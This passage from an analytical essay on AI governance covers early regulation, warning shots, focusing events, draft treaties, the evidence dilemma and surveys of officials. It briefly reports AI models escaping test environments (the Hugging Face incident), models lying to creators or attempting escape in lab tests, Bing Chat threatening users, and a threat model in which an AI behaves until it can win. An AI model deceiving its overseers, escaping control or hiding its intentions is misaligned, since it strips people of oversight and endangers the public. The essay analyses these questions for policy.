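Restrictions on encryption did more harm. The US government limited exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan present the episode as a warning against extraordinary powers. It also shows institutions correcting an early mistake, which should reassure people who would rather err by acting too soon.

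Nuclear power is a more disputed example. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the common view that a public backlash severely limited it in many countries, and some critics of precaution blame excessive fear after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 for America's dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, show that the decline began before the accident. By September 1974, utilities had delayed 57 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors by a year or more. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 and cancelled nine. High interest rates, rising construction costs and weak demand for electricity explain much of this. The accident therefore can't have been the original cause, but regulation may still have contributed, because safety rules can make reactors more expensive to build.

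Cato worries more about who would enforce AI rules than about how the rules are designed. In November 2026, after the Democrats won control of Congress, it urged legislators not to let the executive shut down AI models at its own discretion. A president could use that power against a company whose models produce unwelcome political content, and Cato cites the administration's recent treatment of Anthropic as a warning. It wants the government to prove its case before a judge, with a faster procedure for emergencies.

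Cato also wants an objective trigger, and cites a draft by Anthropic that defines catastrophic risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That threshold is clear once the damage has happened, but beforehand an official or judge must estimate whether a model could cause that much harm. The estimate leaves them much of the discretion that an objective trigger is meant to remove. Cato admits that stronger protection for free speech would slow the response to an emergency.

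A related complaint is that "AI" is too broad a target. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) asks where each risk arises and whether a proposed rule addresses that point. The question is useful, but it doesn't always favour light regulation. Since July 2026, one answer has been that the risk can arise inside a developer's own test environment.

### The case from Washington

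President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, argue that light regulation of AI keeps America strong. In their view, AI will bring growth and military power, America has to stay ahead of China, and rules that slow American companies won't slow Chinese ones. In September 2026, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". Cato expects him to veto any heavy regulation that Congress passes.

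This argument doesn't depend on AI being normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, calls their picture of AI as merely a new tool "deeply wrong" but says their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that because AI is so unusual, the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their means of attack. Winter and Bullock quote a milder version of this concern from Mario Draghi's review of European competitiveness, which urges the EU to close its innovation gap with the United States and China.

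Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about the race. They think that spreading a model's use through the economy matters more than building the best one, and that accidents from careless use happen mostly at home, so a country gains little by lowering its safety standards. They point out that states raced to build nuclear weapons but never raced in the same way to build nuclear power stations. The comparison works for AI in hospitals and banks but doesn't cover weapons and intelligence, which their essay leaves out and where the argument from competition with China is strongest.

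### How often alarms prove false

The case against early rules would be stronger if most early warnings were wrong. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) mainly collects cases in which authorities ignored warnings about real dangers, such as leaded petrol and mercury pollution. In the same report, Hansen and Tickner examine how common false alarms were.

They searched the literature, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and listed 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation. They then checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence had shown, with at least "high confidence" (67% or more), that the activity did not pose that risk.

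Only four of the 88 cases qualified. American officials encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 for fear of a crop disease that did not return, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, hesitated to permit food irradiation, and began a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. About a third of the cases turned out to be real risks, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator acted on, cases where critics looked at only one of several dangers, or measures that reduced one risk but created another.

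The swine flu case shows how a sensible response can go wrong. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey fell ill with a virus similar to the one behind the pandemic of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines for the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated before the programme faltered. The epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. One government adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until a clearer signal appeared. This kind of plan works only if the last step is quick, and others thought distribution would take too long. They had some reason to think so, because in the pandemic of 1957 only about a quarter of the doses had reached people before the massive outbreaks began.

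Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings, but their numbers don't quite support this. The 88 cases came largely from a few books by critics of regulation, while the agency's editors and advisers chose the missed warnings as case studies. Neither set of cases was sampled from all warnings, so four out of 88 can't be treated as an error rate.

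The definition also keeps the count of false alarms low because it requires proof of safety, which is rare. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. If every unsettled case proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30. A commentary from the Cambridge Network questions the decision to leave mobile phones and genetically modified crops among the unsettled cases. The definition also excludes rules against real but small risks, even though such rules can cost far more than they save.

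The analysis refutes the claim that long lists of supposed health scares prove precaution usually fails. It can't show how an early rule for AI would fare. False alarms also do harm that a count of cases doesn't capture. Mazur, who examined old controversies with 30 to 50 years of hindsight, notes that regulators who act on a false warning lose credibility, which weakens their response to the next risk.

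### What would count against each side

Narayanan and Kapoor have made their view easier to test than most by predicting that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They give little weight to persuasion experiments in which people donate a £20 bonus to charity, since many people donate willingly. Clear failures of these predictions would weaken their claim that people assisted by AI can keep up with AI. Rapid adoption in hospitals, courts or power grids without the usual checks would also weaken it, as would repeated serious harm from models that no customer had used.

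The case for expecting institutions to act too late would be weaker if AI agents kept struggling with open-ended research while their benchmark scores rose, or if better data put *r* below 1. A few years without acceleration would be weaker evidence than they seem, because the acceleration that Chan and colleagues describe begins only once AI does all the research.

Cybersecurity may provide evidence sooner. If hospitals and power grid operators fix their vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them with openly available models, institutions will have adapted under time pressure. If attackers stay ahead even after defenders have the same tools, societies will have to supplement resilience with far tighter limits on access to models than Narayanan and Kapoor now think wise.

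## The view that a visible disaster will force action

Some people accept that governments are slow but still expect them to act in time, because they think a visible disaster will persuade politicians where expert warnings have failed. AI researchers call a harmful or alarming event a warning shot if it reveals a larger danger while there is still time to respond. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that governments find it hard to justify action against an abstract risk with a low probability, but after an accident they only have to respond to a failure that has already happened.

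A disaster shortens the lead time because everyone recognises the problem at once and politicians can settle in weeks what they had argued about for years. But officials still need time to set up whatever the politicians decide on, and part of the window for action has passed before the disaster occurs.

### How a problem reaches the agenda

Political scientists have studied this process since John Kingdon's book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon described three streams of activity that mostly run separately (summarised in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, and the policy stream contains proposed solutions. The politics stream includes who is in office, what interest groups want, and what elected officials take the public mood to be. When the three meet, a policy window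 opens, and a proposal that had made no progress for years can reach the government's agenda. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that these windows are brief and that the strongest proposals are well thought out and easy to implement.

A focusing event can push a problem up the policy agenda. Kingdon used the term loosely, and Thomas Birkland defined it more precisely in *After Disaster* (1997). By his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm or reveals possible harm, mostly to one place or community, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

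The tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, is a standard example. Birkland recounts that Congress had by then failed for fourteen years to agree on a law about cleaning up oil spills. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the spill but more than fifteen years after the deadlock began.

Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which will matter. School shootings in the United States attract enormous attention but rarely change the law, because each side heavily promotes its own account of the problem. The accident at Three Mile Island also led to less change than the oil spill, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics were already polarised. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often try to widen or contain an issue after an event.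 AI companies would presumably do the same.

DeLeo and colleagues, who include Birkland, add that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change, which usually comes only after experience with several failures. Even a new law may only increase funding for existing programmes, without anyone asking whether they work. Some disasters do produce regulation, and people tend to remember those, but this research doesn't support the popular claim that disasters generally do.

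### Three crises and what came of them

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a March 2026 paper for Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs. They think rivalry between the United States and China, among other obstacles, makes binding global rules nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis could change this by forcing quick decisions and making vetoes harder to sustain. They examine three past crises, chosen because the responses differed so much.

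The financial crisis of 2007–08 destroyed more than $2 trillion in asset value, and banks failed in all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had extraordinary powers. The G20 governments set up the Financial Stability Board in April 2009 to replace an older forum, and Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010. Regulators agreed the first version of Basel III, which makes banks hold more capital against losses, in December 2010 and its final parts in 2017. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, though the crisis had hurt them too.

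The WannaCry ransomware of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It hit over a third of NHS trusts and cost the NHS £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited two months earlier. A researcher stopped the spread on the evening of the attack by buying a domain name. Britain later centralised its response to cyber emergencies, but the attack led to very little international action because no institution had jurisdiction. Wilkinson and colleagues credit the attack with helping to clarify that states should not attack hospitals, but they also say that UN experts had developed the relevant norms as early as 2015.

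COVID-19 did far more harm but led to less lasting change. The official death toll is above 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency in January 2020 but had no power to enforce a response. National measures ranged from voluntary ones in Sweden to mass quarantines in China, and countries competed for vaccines and blamed one another. WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement only in May 2025, and it contains no binding commitments on fair access to vaccines or on paying for preparedness. Wilkinson and colleagues see little or no durable result, which is slightly harsh because WHO members had also strengthened the binding International Health Regulations in 2024.

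Wilkinson and colleagues draw four factors from these cases. Framing determines whether people see an isolated fault or a shared threat. Somebody needs legitimate authority, so that others accept rapid decisions instead of contesting them. Turning those decisions into action takes existing channels, such as legal mandates and international forums, because crises speed up the use of institutions but rarely create them. The main players' incentives have to stay aligned after the panic passes, or those players will undo the reforms. The response to the financial crisis had all of this. The response to WannaCry had much of it within Britain, and the response to the pandemic had almost none.

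Three contrasting cases can't prove that these factors caused the outcomes, and a crisis is easier to call well framed after it has led to reform. Shared harm was evidently not enough, since the pandemic struck every major power. By Chatham House's own criteria, the AI crises most likely to produce good rules are the ones that least resemble a loss of control. If trading programs caused a market crash, finance ministers would recognise the problem and know whom to call. But if an AI system copied itself out of a laboratory, no established international body would be in charge, and there would be an obvious country to blame.

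### Sleepwalk bias

Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, gives another reason for optimism, arguing that people who predict disasters often underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. Marx thought the ruling classes would fail to act to avert a bloody revolution. Others predicted that natural resources would run out, or that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. Schubert thinks most such cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not acted with determination.

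He suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it. Forecasters also fail to distinguish a prediction of what will happen from a warning of what will happen if nobody acts, so when a warning leads people to prevent the harm, it looks like a failed prediction.

Commenters on Schubert's post pointed to disasters that people foresaw but did not avoid, such as the Second World War and the collapse of major fisheries. As with Hansen and Tickner's false alarms, nobody has drawn a fair sample that would show how common either outcome is. Schubert treats the bias as one consideration that others might outweigh. He adds that optimism can also defeat itself, presumably because people who trust others to act do less themselves.

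The Y2K bug is also an odd precedent for the view that a disaster will force action. Engineers knew about the fault and its exact date years ahead, and they fixed it before anything serious had happened. If forecasters do have sleepwalk bias, that is at least as much reason to expect societies to act on foresight as to expect them to act after a shock.

### If the first clear event comes too late

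A warning helps only if people survive it and remain able to act. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would. They argue that an AI able to overpower humanity would not make a clumsy attempt that gave people time to shut it down. Any disaster that people could recover from would therefore come from a weaker system, and people might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, developers could say that the remedy was a better AI for defence. The forum post *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* adds that the point of no return may come well before the catastrophe itself, and that people may pass it without noticing.

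One reply is that weaker systems with the same faults will probably exist first, and that some of them will misjudge their chances and fail in public. For example, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test but could still be controlled. This reply is convincing for misuse and ordinary accidents, where small incidents are likely to come before large ones. It is much less convincing for a system that judges its chances well, because such a system has a reason to behave until it can win. The first public failure also has to come long enough before a truly dangerous system for societies to act. If AI progress became ten times as fast, as in the example from Chan and colleagues, a gap of one year would shrink to about five weeks.

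People must also connect the disaster with AI. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 analysis that favours halting frontier development, doubts that they would do so if AI helped to cause a pandemic. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, and a pathogen designed with AI may carry no trace of it. An AI developer's records might reveal the connection, unless the culprit had spread the work over several accounts or used an open model.

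Cyberattacks leave better evidence of AI's role. When attackers stole data from nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which they changed their code suggested that they were using AI agents. But identifying AI as a cause does not guarantee regulation. According to the same analysis, governments would respond to an AI-assisted cyberattack by buying more AI for defence, and if a hostile state were responsible, most of the public's anger would fall on that state.

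### Slow harm and familiar harm

Some harms from AI may never produce a single shocking event. Firms could cut jobs one department at a time, and officials could hand decisions to AI systems in steps too small to prompt debate. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that even COVID-19 does not meet the classic definition of a focusing event, because it unfolded over months and experts had expected something like it. The pandemic dominated the agendas of Congress and the press, but when they wrote in 2021 it had not yet led to robust lessons for similar threats.

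They also find no sharp line between an event and a run of bad statistics, which is a partial reply. Swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 spread so quickly that the figures shocked politicians much as a sudden disaster would. A steep rise in unemployment among young office workers might shock them too. For slower changes, governments would have to decide in advance which figure they will act on, as MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest for the automation of AI research.

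Repetition also makes warning signs easier to ignore. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that around 2010 some people said the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and they describe the response as more or less "a collective shrug". Each new attempt is slightly more competent than the last, so it never quite counts as news. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* finds a similar pattern with armed robots. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines, and news outlets treat such assaults as stories about the defence industry.

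Research on policy windows offers some hope, because it suggests that windows open after experience has accumulated. Small incidents could therefore prepare people for the one that finally changes policy. Much seems to depend on whether an incident disrupts daily life. A cyberattack in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security community. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline never reached the pipeline's control systems, but drivers in the south-eastern United States queued for petrol and the White House became involved. If these two cases are typical, incidents inside laboratories are poor warnings for the public, even if specialists learn a lot from them.

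### What fear does to policy

Governments frightened by a disaster may act quickly but badly. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the September 2001 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an excuse.

Fear could also speed up a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who each compare the payoff from deploying AGI first with the payoff from letting the other go first. A catastrophe would harm both sides equally, so a warning that makes it seem worse lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

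Suppose two sides are competing to develop transformative AI and, before counting the risk, leading is worth 100 and following is worth 0. If the risk carries an expected loss of 20 for each side, whoever leads, the payoffs are 80 and −20. If an accident convinces both sides that the expected loss is 60, the payoffs fall to 40 and −60. Leading is still better by 100, so neither side has a new reason to wait. If each side believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the accident gives it a stronger reason to go first.

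With the same numbers, a warning could make both sides prefer a joint halt to racing. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning, and a joint halt is worth 0 to both. Before the accident, racing is worth 30 on average, so both prefer to race. After the accident, it is worth −10, so both would do better to stop together. Neither will stop alone, but both would now benefit from an agreement that each could verify. In the model, too, a warning is decisive only if it changes the payoffs, for example because regulators make companies liable for the damage. This is close to what Chatham House means by aligned incentives.

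Wilkinson and colleagues say that crises often produce rules of some kind, but they don't claim that frightened governments act wisely. They say the quality of the rules depends heavily on what people prepared beforehand.

### Drafting before the event

People who expect a useful warning and people who doubt it give much the same advice, which is to prepare beforehand. In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, the campaigner Holly Elmore (2025) attacks the hope that disasters will bring easy support for AI safety. She wants campaigners to do the slow, ordinary work of persuading people first. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to act at once, also say that any response to a warning will need officials who are already prepared.

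Chatham House's main proposal is the "off-the-shelf" treaty, a text that governments negotiate in calm conditions and keep until they need it. The text should settle the treaty's scope, language and main obligations, include separate modules for different kinds of crisis, and rely on existing means of enforcement where possible. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment to the ozone treaty, which limits a group of refrigerant gases. The United States had led the drafting of such an amendment years before other governments were ready to agree. No sudden disaster persuaded them, so the example suggests that a finished draft is useful whether or not a crisis comes.

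If the great powers can't agree on binding rules now, they may not agree on a draft treaty either. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that a draft doesn't bind anyone, and that governments can leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until they bring the treaty into force. But this moves the hardest bargaining into the crisis, when governments have the least time for it.

Both sides at least have a reason to prepare. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that President Xi Jinping called in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Wilkinson and colleagues also want emergency back-channels, like the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington, and joint investigations so that allies can agree on what caused an incident.

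Governments can prepare at home without other countries' agreement. They could create emergency powers that take effect automatically under defined conditions and let officials demand data from companies or temporarily restrict a system. Wilkinson and colleagues would subject these powers to judicial limits and strict transparency, which partly addresses the Cato Institute's fear of an executive that shuts down models at its own discretion. They would also give AI security institutes a formal role in emergencies, form rapid-response teams among allied countries, and have developers build in ways to halt their systems. They call this approach "explicitly second-best" because they would prefer governments to agree before anything goes wrong.

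In December 2026, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that Congress would override a presidential veto of strong AI rules only after another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack. An override takes the votes of 67 senators and 290 representatives. The event could range from a similar attack that interrupts services ordinary people use to a pandemic caused by AI.

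Wiblin expects a disaster to change the politics of AI in three ways. People who draft AI rules have so far tried to interfere with companies as little as possible, but an angry public might want interference for its own sake. The typical legislator in the debate would know much less about AI than the few who work on it now. Politicians would also have to explain their plan to voters in a simple message, which he guesses will be "ban superintelligence".

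If he is right, a bill written for present conditions could be too cautious or too technical to pass in the weeks that matter, so drafters should prepare versions of different strengths. A slogan also leaves the difficult questions open. Drafters would have to define superintelligence in terms an agency can test, specify whether the ban covers training or only release, and decide what happens to existing systems. Wiblin thinks willingness to act could become 10 or 100 times greater after a severe event. Nobody can measure that, but a far smaller increase would still justify drafting answers now.

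## What keeps decision-makers from understanding the risk

A bill or treaty drafted in advance is useful only if the people who must vote on it can recognise the danger it addresses. Intelligent and well-meaning officials can fail to do so because the evidence doesn't exist yet, because a company holds it, or because they misread evidence they already have.

### Waiting for proof

Bengio and colleagues wrote their 2026 report to help policymakers with the evidence dilemma. Evidence about AI's risks emerges more slowly than the systems improve, so a government may commit too early to measures that don't work, or wait too long to prevent serious harm. Even present harms are hard to measure. Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these crimes are. The evidence on biological weapons is even harder to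 interpret. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices make such weapons, so they added safeguards, though the tests had not proved the models dangerous either.

Many politicians ask for more evidence before they act. When Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers took a more careful position the same year, arguing that the evidence for a risk should meet a high standard if the policy addressing it requires a major commitment.

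Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding evidence of risk before regulating AI can delay that evidence. Much of it would come from developers' own tests, records of incidents and outside audits, which companies have little reason to publish unless a law requires it. A government that waits for evidence before passing such a law may therefore never get the evidence.

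Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how developers work and what they must record. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but it is a reason to pass process rules now. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of frontier models, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had nine of them fully in place in February 2025 and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

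Their main historical example is tobacco. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence" that it was justified. S. J. Green, head of research at British American Tobacco in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run the company's campaign to delay action. He later broke with the company and wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

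The comparison fits AI only in part. The US Surgeon General had concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the tobacco industry was casting doubt on existing evidence. Much of the evidence about an AI catastrophe doesn't exist, and someone who says so may be right. A fairer test of good faith is whether people who ask for evidence also support rules that would produce it. The 17 researchers do call for a registry and incident reporting, but Casper and colleagues complain that the researchers give regulators no particular role in either. They add that five of the 17 had industry ties that the article didn't list.

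Another problem with waiting is that a lack of accidents is weak evidence of safety if the accident would be rare and sudden. The space shuttle *Challenger* made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and that record had encouraged people to neglect safety warnings.

Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their measures would burden companies by pointing out that the largest developers have already promised to do many of the same things. They say less about who would read the results, and risk reports won't resolve the evidence dilemma for an agency that can't judge them.

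### What developers know and officials don't

A developer can study a model for months before anyone outside the company hears of it. Its staff know how they trained the model, which tests it failed and how its agents behaved without close monitoring. Officials mostly know what the company chooses to publish. Economists call this gap information asymmetry.

According to Casper and colleagues, developers published the code and methods behind most leading systems before 2020, but have since become more selective about what they share. In February 2023, Microsoft's new assistant, Bing Chat, sometimes threatened its users. It couldn't harm anyone directly, and Microsoft fixed the problem. But the company never published a report on the technical and management decisions that had led to it, so regulators and other developers could learn little from the case.

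The law can make companies even less open. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, because an engineer's worried email may help the other side win a lawsuit. As a result, the most useful warnings in a company may never be written down in a form that an official could ask to see. Rules that require companies to record risks would counter this incentive.

Even when companies report AI incidents, they can leave out a lot, as the incidents of summer 2026 show. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) note in *AI and the Future of National Security* that three reports on AI systems that had broken out of their test environments differed widely in detail and rigour. They ask what instructions the testers had given the models. Without knowing this, outsiders can't tell whether a model acted unexpectedly or followed a badly written instruction.

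Secrecy about AI models can hide their weaknesses as well as their dangers. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed American national security practitioners for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, and some respondents complained about exaggeration. One wrote that companies keep saying "everything is possible" while their models "fail drastically" in national security work. Officials who can't run their own tests can't tell when a company is exaggerating or find faults in its models. After hearing a few exaggerated claims, they may also dismiss a company's warning as marketing.

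Disclosure can only tell decision-makers what somebody already knows. In a foreword to the survey, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's head, Philip Reiner, write that the people closest to the technology can't agree whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered. Reporting rules can't settle that question, because the answer depends on research that hasn't been done.

### Curves that people misread

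Most people underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria showed students at Penn State University an index of pollution for the five years from 1970 to 1974:

3, 7, 20, 55, 148

Participants were asked to predict the index for 1979 intuitively. The series follows the formula *f*(*t*) = e^*t*, where *t* is the number of years since 1969, so each number is about 2.7 times the one before. The correct answer is e^10, or about 22,000.

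A later study, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, summarises the error with a simple model. People correctly extend an exponential series with a constant growth factor, but the factor they use is much too small. If the true factor is e^*b*, they behave as if it were roughly e^(β*b*), with β typically below 0.2. In the pollution example, a β of 0.2 means growth by a factor of 1.2 a year instead of 2.7. Someone using that factor would expect an index of about 400 in 1979, less than a fiftieth of the correct value.

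Wagenaar and Sagaria also used other series but gave no details of them, so discussion has centred on this one. But the general finding has held up. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots. People extended straight lines accurately and with little bias, but they consistently underestimated noisy exponential growth, whether they pointed to a spot on the graph or named a number. More data doesn't correct the error, as the title of the later study indicates.

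The bias could affect a briefing on AI. Suppose an official learns that METR put the best model's time horizon at 12 hours in February 2026, up from 6 hours one doubling earlier. If the official adds 6 hours for each later doubling period, they would expect a horizon of 30 hours after three periods, which is just over a year at a doubling time of 131 days. If the horizon keeps doubling, it would reach 96 hours by then.

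Still, the experiments don't show that officials make this mistake about AI. The students had to rely on intuition, whereas a minister can ask an analyst to do the calculation (though analysts can misread trends too, as the International Energy Agency did with solar power). The pollution index was also designed to grow exponentially, while nobody knows how long AI will keep its present pace. An official who expects less growth than the trend implies may have misread the chart, or may have a good reason to expect a slowdown.

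Presenting exponential growth as a falling series may help people understand it. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made much smaller errors with this format. When the falling series was shown as numbers, about a quarter of their subjects gave statistically correct answers. For AI, briefers could ask how many pieces a month of expert work, about 160 hours, would have to be cut into for each piece to fit within AI's time horizon. With a 12-hour horizon the answer is about 13, and after two doublings it is between 3 and 4. This is only a way to picture the trend, since real projects don't divide so neatly, and it might not work on a busy minister.

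### When the experts disagree

An official who asks specialists for help will hear incompatible answers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about. Safety researchers averaged 1.9 on the second statement, on a scale where 5 means strong agreement, while academics and engineers averaged about 3. Safety researchers were also much more likely to think that existing methods could produce AGI.

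Much of the dispute is therefore about what AI will be able to do and when, which is easier to investigate than whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A non-expert can ask each side which result in the next year or two would change its mind, and then check whether that result occurs. They can also ask whether a specialist has studied the risk or only the technology, and who pays that specialist. These questions won't make an official an expert, but asking them is better than accepting the most recent advice.

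Decision-makers sometimes mistakenly treat disagreement among experts as a reason to assume that the risk is negligible. In the earlier example of delayed medicine, a one-year delay was justified only if the probability of catastrophe was above 0.6%. Suppose half the experts say 0.1% and the other half say 5%. An official who can't tell which half is right should use something like the average, about 2.5%. To reject the delay, the official would have to be around 90% sure that the lower figure was correct.

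Narayanan and Kapoor reject such estimates, so they would object to the figures themselves. An official who agrees with them can still adopt the precautions both sides support, but will get no guidance on a pause.

Officials can also become more certain than the specialists, so more alarm among officials does not always mean they understand the risk better. In the IST survey, 70% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increases the risk from biological weapons. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that this surprised Melissa Hopkins, a biosecurity adviser at Johns Hopkins University, who finds less agreement among people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories.

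### Little time and few shared sources

Legislators fit AI in between other subjects. At a House subcommittee's discussion in April 2026, described in *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026), one member worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and another about fake pornography. A third feared that an AI system might refuse, on moral grounds, to let American forces take lethal action. These are fair concerns, but a meeting that covers so many can't examine any of them in depth. People in a hurry also tend to treat AI as something they already know, such as software or a social media platform. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) calls this habit the "analogy trap".

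Few members of Congress have technical training. The exceptions include Bill Foster, a physicist who programmed neural networks in the 1990s, and Ted Lieu, who has a computer science degree. Don Beyer began a master's degree in machine learning while in office. All three speak about AI risk in unusual detail. This doesn't show that training made them worried, since Beyer may have enrolled because he was already worried.

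Officials without experts of their own depend on others. Several people in the IST survey linked senior officials' lack of technical skill to reliance on companies whose claims the government can't check. Brussels has a similar problem. According to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior-level meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, and only one was with academics.

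Policymakers are increasingly getting information from AI products. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports a Penta Group survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. AI informed the views of 27% of them on a topic, up from 17% in 2025. This put AI level with experts and web searches. Using AI may help an overworked aide understand a technical paper, but it also means some officials learn about AI from products whose makers they may have to regulate.

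Even a clear warning is of limited use to people who don't trust its source, such as legislators who suspect a political campaign. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that the leading companies were building systems they would be unable to control. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, called the subject "scary stuff" on television. Cruz also shared posts that questioned whether Coxon was working with non-profits that donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave had been his own.

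### What decision-makers say they believe

Until recently, few researchers had asked American policymakers what they thought about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier study, a survey of 690 local officials.

The IST survey is much more relevant to transformative AI. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 of the roughly 350 people invited completed it. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service, and they included retired generals and former under secretaries. Their median forecast for AGI was 2032. While 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would come before AGI, the same share doubted it.

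The respondents' median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 15% to 75%. But only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Evidently, many of them don't equate a loss of control with mass death, or they understood "outside human control" in different ways.

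In its most quoted result, IST reports that 61% of the 56 people who gave a definite answer to both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the highest level they considered acceptable. That is about 34 people, or just under a third of the whole sample. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, which leaves 25 who clearly thought the risk too high.

The 111 respondents also don't represent officials in general. IST recruited them through professional networks and recommendations, and 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The survey closed just before the Hugging Face attack became public, so it doesn't capture any change of mind that followed.

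Respondents widely agreed in their written answers that the national security community underestimates how fast AI is advancing. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one person wrote. These are informed opinions about colleagues, but they don't measure what those colleagues believe. Slow procurement would provoke the same complaint even if everyone involved understood the technology.

The evidence about Congress consists mostly of public statements. In June 2026 the Washington news outlet NOTUS published a database of 256 members, described in *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*. Nearly 70% of the Republicans appeared generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats generally critical. Only ten members gave interviews, and 38 others sent statements. The journalist, Anusha Mathur, calls her method subjective. After she wrote to members, anxious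 staff called to object to the label "critical", and about a dozen Democrats ended up in other categories, so the database partly reflects how politicians want to appear.

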